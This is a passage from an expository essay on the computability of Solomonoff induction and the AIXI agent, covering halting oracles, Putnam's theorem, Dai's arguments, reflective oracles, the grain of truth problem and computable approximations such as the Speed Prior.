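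Suppose a program could approximate all of M's predictions from below. We use it to build a sequence, starting with a run of 1s. We search through longer and longer runs until we find one after which the program's lower estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, and we put a 0 after that run. Then we start a new run of 1s and repeat the process indefinitely. Each search succeeds because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, whatever came before, so M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

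Every search ends, so a program can print the whole sequence. M's predictions must therefore converge to the correct bits. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

The proof needs estimates of the probability of a 1 that only rise, so that once an estimate exceeds 1/2, the true probability does too. With limit-computable estimates, which can also fall, we might put a 0 after a run because the estimate was 0.6, and later see the estimate fall to 0.1. M would then have predicted the 0 well. The same proof also rules out approximation from above, since we could wait until an upper estimate of the probability of a 0 fell below 1/2.

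### What limit computability leaves out

Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer, but without knowing how close that answer is to the correct one.

No program can estimate M's predictions with guaranteed margins of error that shrink to zero. If one could, we could run it until the margin was as small as we liked, so the predictions would be computable, and they are not. For the same reason, no program can calculate how many stages are enough for a given accuracy.

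As Sterkenburg points out, limit computability also lacks the assurance, which semicomputability provides, that later estimates are at least as accurate as earlier ones.

A machine with a halting oracle can determine when an estimate has settled. It asks whether the estimate will ever move more than a thousandth from its current value, repeats the question at later stages until the answer is no, and then uses the current estimate. H1 is therefore enough for any limit-computable function.

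### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step, it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know its environment, so it predicts with a mixture of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It takes the action with the highest value, which is the expected sum of future rewards if it continues to act as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, so that the sum is finite.

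No program can act as AIXI does, whichever universal machine defines AIXI's weights. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that such a program exists and building an environment around it. The environment gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable because the program is, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. While AIXI follows the program, it learns to predict the rewards its own actions bring, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. But the expected value of deviating is always at least w, because this environment would then give reward 1 forever. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from the program, which contradicts the assumption that the program acts as AIXI does.

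Like M's predictions, the values of AIXI's actions are limit computable, but choosing the best action also requires comparing them. If one value is higher, good enough estimates will eventually show it, but if two values are equal, the estimates may keep getting closer without ever showing a tie. Leike and Hutter use ties to build an environment in which an optimal agent has to answer Pi-2 questions, such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

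In the following environment, an agent's single choice between actions α and β would settle the twin prime conjecture. The agent chooses α if the two are equally good. Action β gives reward 1 forever. The result of α depends on a hidden number i, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the agent chooses α, the environment searches for a pair of twin primes above i. It gives reward 1 forever if it finds one, and no reward otherwise. If the conjecture is true, α is exactly as good as β, so the agent chooses α. If it is false, α gives no reward for all sufficiently large i, so β is slightly better and the agent chooses β.

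The agent would gain almost nothing by getting this right. There are twin primes above a million, so α can fail only if i is at least a million, which has a probability of at most 2^(−1,000,000). An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best can ignore such differences. Leike and Hutter show that, for any fixed ε above 0, some version of AIXI that stays within ε of the highest achievable value is limit computable. Their earlier paper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), adds that ε can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate, so the agent's value can converge to the optimum.

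| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Delta-2 | Delta-1 |
| AIXI | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | Delta-4 | Delta-3 |

The levels in the table are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter also state that exactly optimal AIXI is not limit computable, but their proofs cover slightly less. The argument from ties concerns an agent that already knows its environment, whereas AIXI has to learn about its own. For AIXI, they prove that exactly optimal behavior is not limit computable under Hutter's original definition of value, with a suitably chosen universal machine. Under the definition they prefer, they prove that H2 is enough to compute it and that no ordinary program can, but not whether H1 is enough.

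The original definition takes the rewards up to some time, weights them by the probability that the interaction lasts that long, and lets the time go to infinity. A reward therefore counts only in histories that continue forever. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the original definition chooses β. Leike and Hutter's definition counts each reward when it arrives, so an agent using it chooses α. This change also moves the agent down one level in the table, because its value no longer depends on which histories last forever.

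Allowing a margin doesn't always remove the need for a halting oracle. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which any agent that stays within 1/9 of AIXI's optimal value can solve the halting problem. Its mixture gives a large weight to an environment where, after certain observations, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while action β gives 1 forever if a particular program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Whether the program halts determines which action is better, and the difference in value is at least 1/8, so an agent that chooses wrongly falls outside the 1/9 margin.

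An agent can avoid this problem if it knows that its environment is computable and never stops responding. It can ignore rewards so far in the future that together they count for less than half the margin, and calculate the rest by a finite search, so a computer can run the agent. AIXI can't do this because its mixture includes environments that may stop responding, and whether an environment will stop is a halting question.

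### Should an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter propose that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit computable. Leike's reason, given in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is that such agents are "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice", meaning by an ordinary Turing machine. M's predictions are limit computable, and so is AIXI if it is allowed to fall short of optimal by a small margin, but the measure mixture is not limit computable for some universal machines.

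The requirement has proved useful because it gave Leike and Hutter a reason to replace the original definition of AIXI's value. Under that definition, the agent's choices depended on the whole infinite future, which made them difficult to approximate. The replacement also corrected the agent's goal, so that it no longer passed up a large reward in order to survive.

But limit computability is a weak requirement, since the halting problem meets it. A program can first answer "runs forever" about any program it is given, then run that program and change the answer to "halts" if it stops. It revises each answer at most once, and every answer is eventually correct. This doesn't solve the halting problem in practice, because we can never rely on the answer "runs forever".

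Sterkenburg makes a similar objection about prediction. A forecaster has to stop the approximation and give a forecast before the next bit arrives. If a program decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable, and no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. If no program could make that decision, we can't carry out the method. A forecaster who stops early could still do well on many sequences, but that would have to be shown for the particular stopping rule, since it doesn't follow from M's guarantee.

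Sterkenburg also considers counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method, but no predictor in this class is the best. For any limit-computable predictor, a machine with a halting oracle can print a sequence by repeatedly choosing a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 0.6. Another limit-computable predictor gets every bit of that sequence right.

An ideal probably doesn't have to be limit computable to be useful. The error bound for M depends on dominance, which the measure mixture also has, so the measure mixture predicts well even where a halting oracle couldn't calculate it. And if exact AIXI fails to be limit computable only because of ties, the failure hardly matters, since an agent that ignores tiny differences in value is limit computable and does almost as well. Limit computability is a reasonable requirement for an ideal that we hope to approach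 by running one program for longer and longer, but it doesn't tell us how good the program's answers will be after any particular amount of time.

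## Can Solomonoff induction predict a world that contains an oracle?

Running Solomonoff induction exactly requires a halting oracle, but its hypotheses are all ordinary programs. If we suppose that a reasoner could have an oracle, we should allow that the world might contain one too, either in a device that answers halting questions or in a second reasoner as powerful as the first. M's error bound assumes that the data come from a computable distribution, so it doesn't cover such a world.

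### Putnam's theorem

Making the predictor stronger doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic result in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's project to develop an inductive logic. Putnam required that a universal prediction method eventually pick up every computable pattern and that a computer be able to carry it out. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both requirements, using the construction that showed why no computable measure can dominate all the others.

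For any computable predictor p, a program can print a sequence by always choosing a bit to which p assigns probability at most 0.6. The sequence is computable, but p's predictions never converge on the correct bits. p's log loss grows by at least 0.73 bits at every step, while a predictor that ran the program would have zero loss.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) if k of the first n bits were 1s. Before any data this is 1/2, so we can start with a 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so we choose a 1. The probability returns to 1/2 and we choose a 0, then it falls to 2/5 and we choose a 1. The sequence continues as 010101..., and although it only alternates, Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

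M meets Putnam's first condition and fails the second. For any limit-computable predictor, including M, a machine with H1, the ordinary halting oracle, can print a sequence that the predictor never learns. If we replace the ordinary programs in the definition of M with machines that use H1, the new predictor learns that sequence. But running it requires H2, and a machine with H2 can print a sequence that the new predictor never learns.

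| Machines in the definition | Learns every distribution computable with | Oracle needed to run it | Oracle needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | no oracle | H1 | H1 |
| Machines with H1 | H1 | H2 | H2 |
| Machines with H2 | H2 | H3 | H3 |

Sterkenburg points out that the same limit applies at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A predictor that learns everything computable with a given oracle can't itself be computable with that oracle.

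### Dai's arguments from Berry and Tarski

The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks the trouble affects every prior we could write down. His *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009) starts from an old puzzle about the phrase "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under twenty words describes". The phrase has twelve words, so it seems to describe a number that no phrase of under twenty words describes.

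Dai argues that no prior over the whole numbers is universal. For any such prior P, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, but it takes only a few symbols to write, so x has a short description. A universal prior should favour anything with a short description, but P gives x almost no probability.

Another participant, Abram Demski, asked whether the argument depends on equating probability with shortness of description. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance, the property that a prior gives everything at least a fixed fraction of the probability any rival gives it. For each n, let xₙ be the smallest number to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. A rival prior gives xₙ the probability 1/3ⁿ and divides the remaining probability in proportion to P. The ratio of the rival's probability for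 xₙ to P's grows without limit as n increases, so P doesn't dominate the rival. Defining the rival takes a language at most one step richer than the one that defines P.

The argument reveals a gap in M but no contradiction. Consider the first string, in some standard order, to which M gives at most 2^(−1,000). A machine with H1 can use this short description to find the string, but no ordinary program of under 1,000 bits prints it, because such a program would raise M's value above 2^(−1,000). A commenter on Dai's later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, objected that Solomonoff induction doesn't count something only an oracle machine can follow as a description. Dai answered that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that would find the string and show it to us. Another commenter proposed that we would then redefine "computable" to include the device's output. That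 would give us a new prior, and Dai's argument would apply to it too.

Dai's other argument uses Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal system can define truth for its own statements. Suppose we replace programs with descriptions in some powerful logic, so that the prior covers many uncomputable worlds. An alien then shows us a device and claims that it correctly decides whether any given statement of that logic is true. The logic can't describe such a device, so the prior gives the alien's claim probability zero, whereas a person would give it a small positive probability.

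Tarski's theorem doesn't show that Dai's device is impossible, because the device answers questions only about the logic, and the universe around it may be richer than anything the logic describes. H1 is consistent for a similar reason, since it answers only about machines that don't use it. One reader thought zero was correct, because a device that answered every question about the universe, including questions about itself, would lead to a contradiction. It would, and the machine D shows the same thing for halting, but Dai's device doesn't have to answer all of those questions. So Dai is still right that whatever formal language we use for the hypotheses, we can describe a world that they leave out.

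### Competing only with computable reasoners

Yudkowsky replied in the 2009 discussion that M is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe, and doesn't assume that the universe itself is computable. Those distributions include those of a person reasoning about uncomputable things, if the person's reasoning is computable. The regret bound supports this, because M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant on every sequence, computable or not.

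The reply needs only a claim about reasoners, the original Church–Turing thesis that any method a person could follow mechanically is computable. It does not need the physical Church–Turing thesis, that nature is computable, which is hard to assess. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg compares this defence of M to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail but held that it succeeds if any method does.

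Dai tested the reply with a game. A being with a hypercomputer chooses the sequence, and a player guesses whichever bit M assigns the higher probability. The being always chooses the opposite bit, so the player is never right. The rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. If it weren't, the sequence would be all 1s from some point on, M would eventually assign 1 the higher probability, and the player would start guessing correctly. A trivial computable rule therefore beats the player by an unlimited number of correct guesses.

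Yudkowsky answered that the score should depend on probabilities. In Dai's game, M assigns every actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step, while a predictor that treats the sequence as fair coin tosses loses exactly one. The regret bound limits M's total excess loss over the coin predictor to that predictor's complexity. If the complexity is 10 bits, M can assign the actual bit a probability below 0.49 at most 343 times in the infinite sequence, because each such prediction adds more than 0.029 bits to the excess. M's probabilities therefore approach 1/2. A player who used them to randomise would be right about half the time, even against this opponent.

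So M's probabilities remain competitive in an uncomputable world, but choices based on them may not be. Hutter's bound on wrong guesses doesn't contradict this, since it applies only when the data come from a computable distribution.

Yudkowsky then asked for an example without a malicious opponent, and Dai offered one based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is, roughly, the longest time that any halting program of size n runs, and it eventually outgrows every computable function. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, BB(2) ones and a zero, BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100), and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0. A person who knows how the sequence is built can prove that always betting on 1 pays more than always betting on 0, even without being able to calculate the later runs. A player who uses M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability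 above 2^(−100). Dai expects this to happen at points that are easy to describe, such as when a run reaches twice the length of the previous one. Once the runs are long enough, they never end at such points, so he concludes that M's player falls behind constant betting on 1 by an amount that grows without limit.

This example is less convincing than the first because Dai doesn't prove that M keeps giving these places more than 2^(−100). A program that ends every run at twice the length of the last one drops out at its first wrong prediction. A program that waits until the nth run to do this generally has to encode n, so its weight shrinks as n grows. The losses may therefore stop, though perhaps only after an astronomical number of runs.

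But Dai's underlying point doesn't depend on the example. People can reason with probabilities they can't calculate, and can sometimes prove that one action has a higher expected payoff than another. The regret bound compares M with predictors that produce computable probabilities, and doesn't guarantee equally good decisions.

Demski raised a different difficulty. Other uncomputable priors dominate M, so M isn't the only prior that does as well as every computable predictor. A person limited to computable methods can't do much better than M. But Sterkenburg objects that if only computable methods count as possible methods, M isn't one of them, so that person can't use M either.

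### The answers of a halting oracle

Suppose the world contains a device that prints the answers of a halting oracle in order, where bit e is 1 if program e halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program prints this sequence, but M predicts it very well because the first n answers contain much less than n bits of information.

We can work out the first n answers if we know how many of the first n programs halt. If the number is k, we run all n programs in parallel until k of them have halted. The others never will, so we can write down every answer. Since k lies between 0 and n, we can write it in about log₂ n bits.

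An ordinary program can include k and follow this procedure. To cover the first million answers, it can use the first 2²⁰ (1,048,576) programs. Writing k takes 21 bits, and writing the exponent 20 in a form that shows where it ends takes 9 more. M's total loss on the first million answers is therefore at most 30 bits plus the length of the fixed procedure. If the procedure takes 1,000 bits, M gives the actual answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,030 times in a million. Assigning a probability of 1/2 to every answer would produce a loss of a million bits.

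In general, M's loss on the first n answers is at most log₂ n, plus a much smaller term of about 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a constant. This agrees with a lemma Janis Barzdins proved in the 1960s. The lemma says that for any set whose members a program can list, about log₂ n bits are enough to describe the first n answers to someone who knows n, and that some such sets require that many.

M still gives the infinite sequence probability zero. Suppose instead that M's values for longer and longer initial pieces levelled off at some w above 0. We could then choose a fraction r slightly below w, and an initial piece long enough for M's value to be less than 2r. Among the continuations of any given length, only the correct one would have a value above r, because two such values would add up to more than M's value for the initial piece. A program could therefore find the correct continuation by estimating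 the continuations' values from below until one exceeded r, which would make the halting sequence computable, and it isn't.

So M rules out the hypothesis that the device answers correctly forever, but its average loss per answer still shrinks to zero. Both are possible because after any finite number of answers, some ordinary programs agree with all of them. One such program has a large enough k built in and will go wrong only later. A person who gives the hypothesis of a true halting oracle a probability of one in a thousand believes something that M can't represent. If the person is computable, this belief can improve their predictions over M's by at most a constant. A reasoner with a halting oracle would have zero loss, but its advantage over M would still grow only like log n.

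A computer can't imitate M here by trying every k. A program with k too small prints a 0 for some program that halts later, and one with k too large waits forever for another program to halt. M's exact values leave out the programs that wait forever, and calculating those values requires a halting oracle.

### Chaitin's Omega

The device can also give the same information in a form that M can't predict, by printing the binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Ω. This is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts, on a machine where no halting program is the beginning of another. Each halting program of length m adds 2^(−m) to Ω.

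The first n digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt, by the method that worked for the earlier running total. Once the total weight of the programs that have halted reaches the number given by these digits, no other program of up to n bits can halt. Twenty digits are enough to cover all bit strings of up to 20 bits, of which there are about two million.

These digits can't be compressed by more than a constant number of bits. The proof adapts Berry's paradox. Suppose a program much shorter than n bits printed the first n digits. We could extend it to find every halting program of up to n bits and then print the first string that none of them prints. The extended program would still have fewer than n bits, so it would be one of those halting programs and would have to print a string that it doesn't print, which is a contradiction.

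A theorem of Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr extends this from single programs to M's weighted sum. M's total loss on the first n digits of Ω is at least n minus a constant and, by comparison with the coin predictor, at most n plus a constant, so on average M does no better than guessing.

Yudkowsky's reply holds here too. Someone correctly convinced that the digits are those of Ω can't calculate them without an oracle, and no computable predictor can beat guessing by more than a constant in total. But M now does much worse relative to a reasoner with H1, which can calculate every digit, so M falls behind by about one bit per digit.

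M can use the digits of Ω even though it can't predict them. Suppose the device prints the first digit of Ω, then the halting answers for all one-bit programs, then the second digit, then the answers for all two-bit programs, and so on. An ordinary program can treat the digits as coin tosses and calculate the answers from them. If the digits were wrong, the program might never finish calculating, but M includes such programs. M's loss is therefore at most one bit per digit of Ω plus a constant. The answers soon make up almost the whole sequence, but they add nothing to this bound.

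### Predictors that belong to their own class

A world that contains another ideal reasoner is harder to model. Fallenstein and colleagues note that AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI, because its hypotheses are ordinary programs and AIXI isn't one. Giving both players a more powerful halting oracle doesn't help, because each player is still too complex to be among the other's hypotheses. Their alternative replaces the ordinary programs with probabilistic machines that use a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about whether a machine using the same oracle will produce a given output with probability above some threshold, and it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

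Each hypothesis in Fallenstein and colleagues' reflective Solomonoff induction is a machine T that reads the data so far and returns the next bit. Some of these machines run forever, so the construction replaces T with a machine N that almost surely stops. N queries the oracle on whether T returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, N returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it moves the threshold to 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and repeats, halving the range of possible probabilities each time.

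If T always stops and returns 1 with probability q, the oracle's answers are the binary digits of q. N returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so it returns 1 with total probability q. If T sometimes runs forever, N still returns each bit at least as often as T does, and the oracle's answers determine how N divides the remaining probability between 0 and 1.

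To make a prediction, the reflective predictor picks one of these machines at random, favouring short ones. It accepts the machine with probability equal to the machine's chance of producing the data so far, and otherwise starts again. The accepted machine supplies the next bit. This amounts to Bayesian updating, and a machine with the reflective oracle can carry out every step. The predictor is therefore one of its own hypotheses, and Fallenstein and colleagues report a theorem that its predictions converge on the correct probabilities in any environment that such a machine can produce.

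One of these environments returns whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, as in Putnam's proof. Like the machine that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, it ends up producing coin tosses, and the predictor correctly settles on a probability of 1/2.

A program can approximate the usual weights for programs only from below, and the weights may not add up to 1. As with M, the predictions are then quotients, which may be harder to approximate. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a machine Q that has access to its own description. Q approximates the numerator from below and gets the denominator by querying the oracle about Q itself, as though the oracle had already filled in Q's missing probabilities. The completed version of Q belongs to the class of strategies and dominates every member of it, whereas M dominates every computable measure but is not itself a computable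 measure.

This doesn't make the reflective predictor universal. Wyeth and colleagues show that if the oracle is limit computable, the class contains every computable environment and some noncomputable ones, all of them limit computable. A machine with H1 can calculate the predictor's probabilities and print a sequence that it fails to predict. Every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, but by Putnam's argument no single oracle works for all of them. Reflective oracles allow the class to include environments that contain other reasoners as strong as the predictor. Dai's arguments apply to the resulting priors as they do to M.

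Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective version of AIXI in the same way. This version also avoids the trouble that ties cause for exact AIXI. Suppose actions α and β have expected values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues build a machine that returns α with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, and ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal.

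### The grain of truth problem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat the same game forever can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. The theorem requires that each player's beliefs give some positive weight, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. But the others are also playing best responses to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

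Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player's strategy is to cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the opponent is using is also in this small class, so the class solves the problem. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer solves the problem because the best response may be outside it.

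Leike and colleagues proposed the first large class in 2016, consisting of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can carry out. It includes every computable strategy. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and their 2025 paper does. Each player uses the dominant strategy Q as a model of every opponent and plays a best response. A machine with the oracle can compute this response, so the response belongs to the class and Q gives it positive weight. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and play eventually comes close to that of a near-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

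In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the present round each end up choosing heads about half the time. A Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomness, but the oracle introduces randomness when the two choices have exactly equal value.

Earlier work had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar showed that, in many games, four plausible requirements on a class of strategies conflict. One of them is that if the class contains a strategy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the first would make with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class breaks this requirement. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the move machine number t would make and plays the opposite. Each deterministic machine therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would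 never make.

In a different argument, Dean Foster and Peyton Young shift the payoffs by small random real numbers. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players don't randomise in Matching Pennies, and they either fail to predict each other or miss an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real shifts. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs through the way it fills in missing probabilities, so it can make the two actions exactly equal in value.

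A Bayes-optimal player who doesn't know the rules of the game may avoid an unfamiliar action forever because one mistake could do permanent damage, and so never learn that the action is good. A player who uses Thompson sampling explores more. The player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues show that if every player does this, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of the best response approaches 1. The players needn't know at the start that they have opponents, and their strategies are limit computable.

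These theorems don't guarantee a good outcome. Leike points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may never come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. Whether they cooperate depends on their priors and on chance.

The theorems about several players also assume that they all use the same reflective oracle. A player with a different one might not belong to the class the others consider. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

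## Do computable approximations keep the guarantees?

Real computers have no halting or reflective oracle, so they can only approximate Solomonoff induction. M's error bound covers data from every computable source. A computable approximation can keep a similar bound for sources that are quick enough to compute, but not for all computable sources.

### Running every program for a while

The most direct approximation stops the staged procedure for M at some stage N. It then combines the next-bit predictions of the programs of up to N bits that have printed the data x within N steps, using their usual weights. If no program has printed x yet, we can forecast 1/2.

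For any fixed x, these forecasts converge on M's prediction as N grows, but the computation required grows quickly. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about eight million years to run each for 100 steps.

At each stage we can calculate bounds on the error, but they need not shrink. In the earlier example with four programs, if program 0 never outputs anything, the bounds on M's probability for a 0 stay at 2/7 and 6/7 at every later stage.

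A single stage does keep a finite version of the error bound. Suppose a program of K bits prints the first n bits of the data within N steps. Then the stage-N estimate for every prefix of those n bits is at least 2^(−K). By the same halving argument as for M, the forecaster gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most K times in those n bits.

To keep forecasting forever, we can divide the data into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 bits and so on, and use a larger N for each block. If the program prints everything up to the end of each block within that block's N steps, the forecaster makes at most K such mistakes per block. The first million bits fall into 20 blocks, so with K = 1,000 the forecaster makes at most 20,000 mistakes on them, while M would make at most 1,000 on data of any length.

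### Why no stopping rule is enough

The choice of N is a stopping rule, so Sterkenburg's objection to limit-computable forecasts applies to it. If a program chooses N, the forecasts fail on some computable sequence. For the block forecaster, program d generates such a sequence by calculating each forecast in turn and printing a bit to which the forecast assigns a probability of 1/2 or less.

Program d may be only a few thousand bits long, so M makes at most a few thousand mistakes on its output. The block forecaster also includes d among its programs, but d never prints its next bit within the N-step limit, because it must first carry out the whole stage-N calculation, which takes more than N steps. Raising N doesn't help, because it adds more steps to d's calculation than to the limit.

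It doesn't help to use a more cautious rule, such as waiting until the forecast has moved by less than a thousandth over the last million stages. The forecasts converge, so the wait always ends, and the rule gives another computable forecaster. The program that defeats it waits for the forecast to settle in the same way, then prints the opposite of the predicted bit.

Tossing coins to decide when to stop doesn't help either. If the tossing is certain to end, a program can calculate the average forecast to any desired accuracy, so Putnam's theorem applies to the average. The forecaster's expected log loss is at least that of the average forecast.

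### Charging for running time

Deadlines are abrupt, since a program that takes N + 1 steps gets no weight at all. We can instead reduce a program's weight gradually as it runs. Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity in the 1970s that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. The corresponding prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x),

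where p runs over the same minimal programs as in M(x), and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x.

A computer can calculate S(x) with a guaranteed margin of error. If a program has not printed x after T steps, its weight will be divided by more than T. The weights add up to at most 1 before this division, so all the remaining programs together add less than 1/T to S(x). In the four-program example, once program 0 has run for a billion steps without printing anything, it can add less than half a billionth to S(01), so whether it ever prints anything barely affects the result.

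The loss on a sequence now depends on how fast a program can print it. If a program of K bits prints the first n bits in t steps, S assigns those n bits a probability of at least 2^(−K)/t, so the total log loss is at most K + log₂ t bits. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps, this bound is about 1,040 bits on the first million bits of data, compared with 1,000 for M. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound is K + n bits, which is worse than the n-bit loss from assigning each bit a probability of 1/2.

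In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a similar prior, the Speed Prior. It comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so a program that needs t steps first succeeds in about phase ℓ + log₂ t. Schmidhuber gave phase i the weight 2^(−i) and weighted each program within it by 2^(−ℓ), which makes a program's contribution roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t. He justified the penalty on running time by assuming that data which take a very long time to compute are correspondingly improbable in our world, an assumption that is not part of M.

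Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that a prior like S predicts well if the data come from a distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n. They left open whether Schmidhuber's own prior predicts well when the data are random.

Putnam's argument also limits how fast such a prior can be. If a program could calculate S's predictions in polynomial time, another program could print, also in polynomial time, a sequence that always goes against them. S would lose at least about 0.7 bits per step on this sequence. But by the bound above, its total loss on any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time grows only like log n. So a predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence at this rate must take more than polynomial time.

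### Do different approximations agree?

The usual reply to the complaint that M is uncomputable is that it can be approximated. Another complaint is that M is arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten 0s, one machine may give more weight to a program that prints 0s forever, while another gives more weight to a program that prints ten 0s and then only 1s. The usual reply is that these differences disappear with enough data. If the data come from a computable distribution, both versions of M converge on the true probabilities, and therefore on each other.

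Sterkenburg reports the philosopher Sven Neth's 2023 argument that nobody can use both replies. The reply about arbitrariness relies on convergence, but two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when the data are computable.

A small change to one approximation can produce a lasting disagreement. Let p be the block forecaster, and let D be the sequence on which it fails. Define a second forecaster p′ that gives half its initial weight to p and half to the hypothesis that the data are D. The change is reasonable because an ordinary program prints D, so M includes that hypothesis too. On any data, p′ loses at most one bit more than p.

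Suppose the data are D. After ten bits, p has given the data a probability of at most 1/1,024, so p′ gives a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that they will continue as D. From then on p′ predicts almost perfectly, while p never gives the next bit a probability of more than 1/2. More data increase the disagreement. p′ also has a defeating sequence, which a third forecaster could add.

A defender might reply that approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the reasoner's real degrees of belief are those given by M. This avoids the dilemma only if a physical reasoner can have uncomputable degrees of belief. If a reasoner's beliefs are whatever guides its predictions and choices, and a computer could simulate the reasoner, then those beliefs are computable.

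We can restore agreement by restricting the sources to a list of distributions that programs can calculate within a fixed time limit. Two forecasters that average over this list with different positive weights are both computable, and if the data come from a distribution on the list, both converge on it. They also give probability zero to exactly the same infinite sequences, some of them computable. The two replies therefore work together for this limited class of sources, but anyone who relies on them has to defend the limit, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

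### What counts as an approximation?

Sterkenburg makes the stronger claim that every computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and finite bound.

A forecaster that commits the gambler's fallacy might always give a 90 per cent probability to the opposite of the last bit. We can build a machine that starts by reading one bit of input. If the bit is 1, the machine uses the rest of the input as coin tosses to print a sequence with the gambler's probabilities. If it is 0, the machine waits a trillion steps and then imitates an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal because it can run any program after the wait. But at every stage before the trillionth, only the gambler's programs have printed anything, so the approximation makes the gambler's forecasts.

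Sterkenburg uses this point to argue against the idea that progress in machine learning is progress towards Solomonoff's ideal. Someone could describe any methods the field had developed as a stage towards that ideal. He adds that advice to approximate M doesn't help anyone choose a machine or judge which approximations are better in the short term, and means little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

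The best answer is to fix the machine in advance and measure how far a method is from that machine's ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, do this for the mixture of all computable measures, which they call ξ. The gap between ξ and a predictor ρ is the expected extra log loss of ρ, in bits, when the data come from ξ. By this measure, the gap between the gambler and the ideal of the machine that waits grows without limit, because that ideal gives positive probability to an endless sequence of 0s, and the gambler loses 3.3 bits at every step of it.

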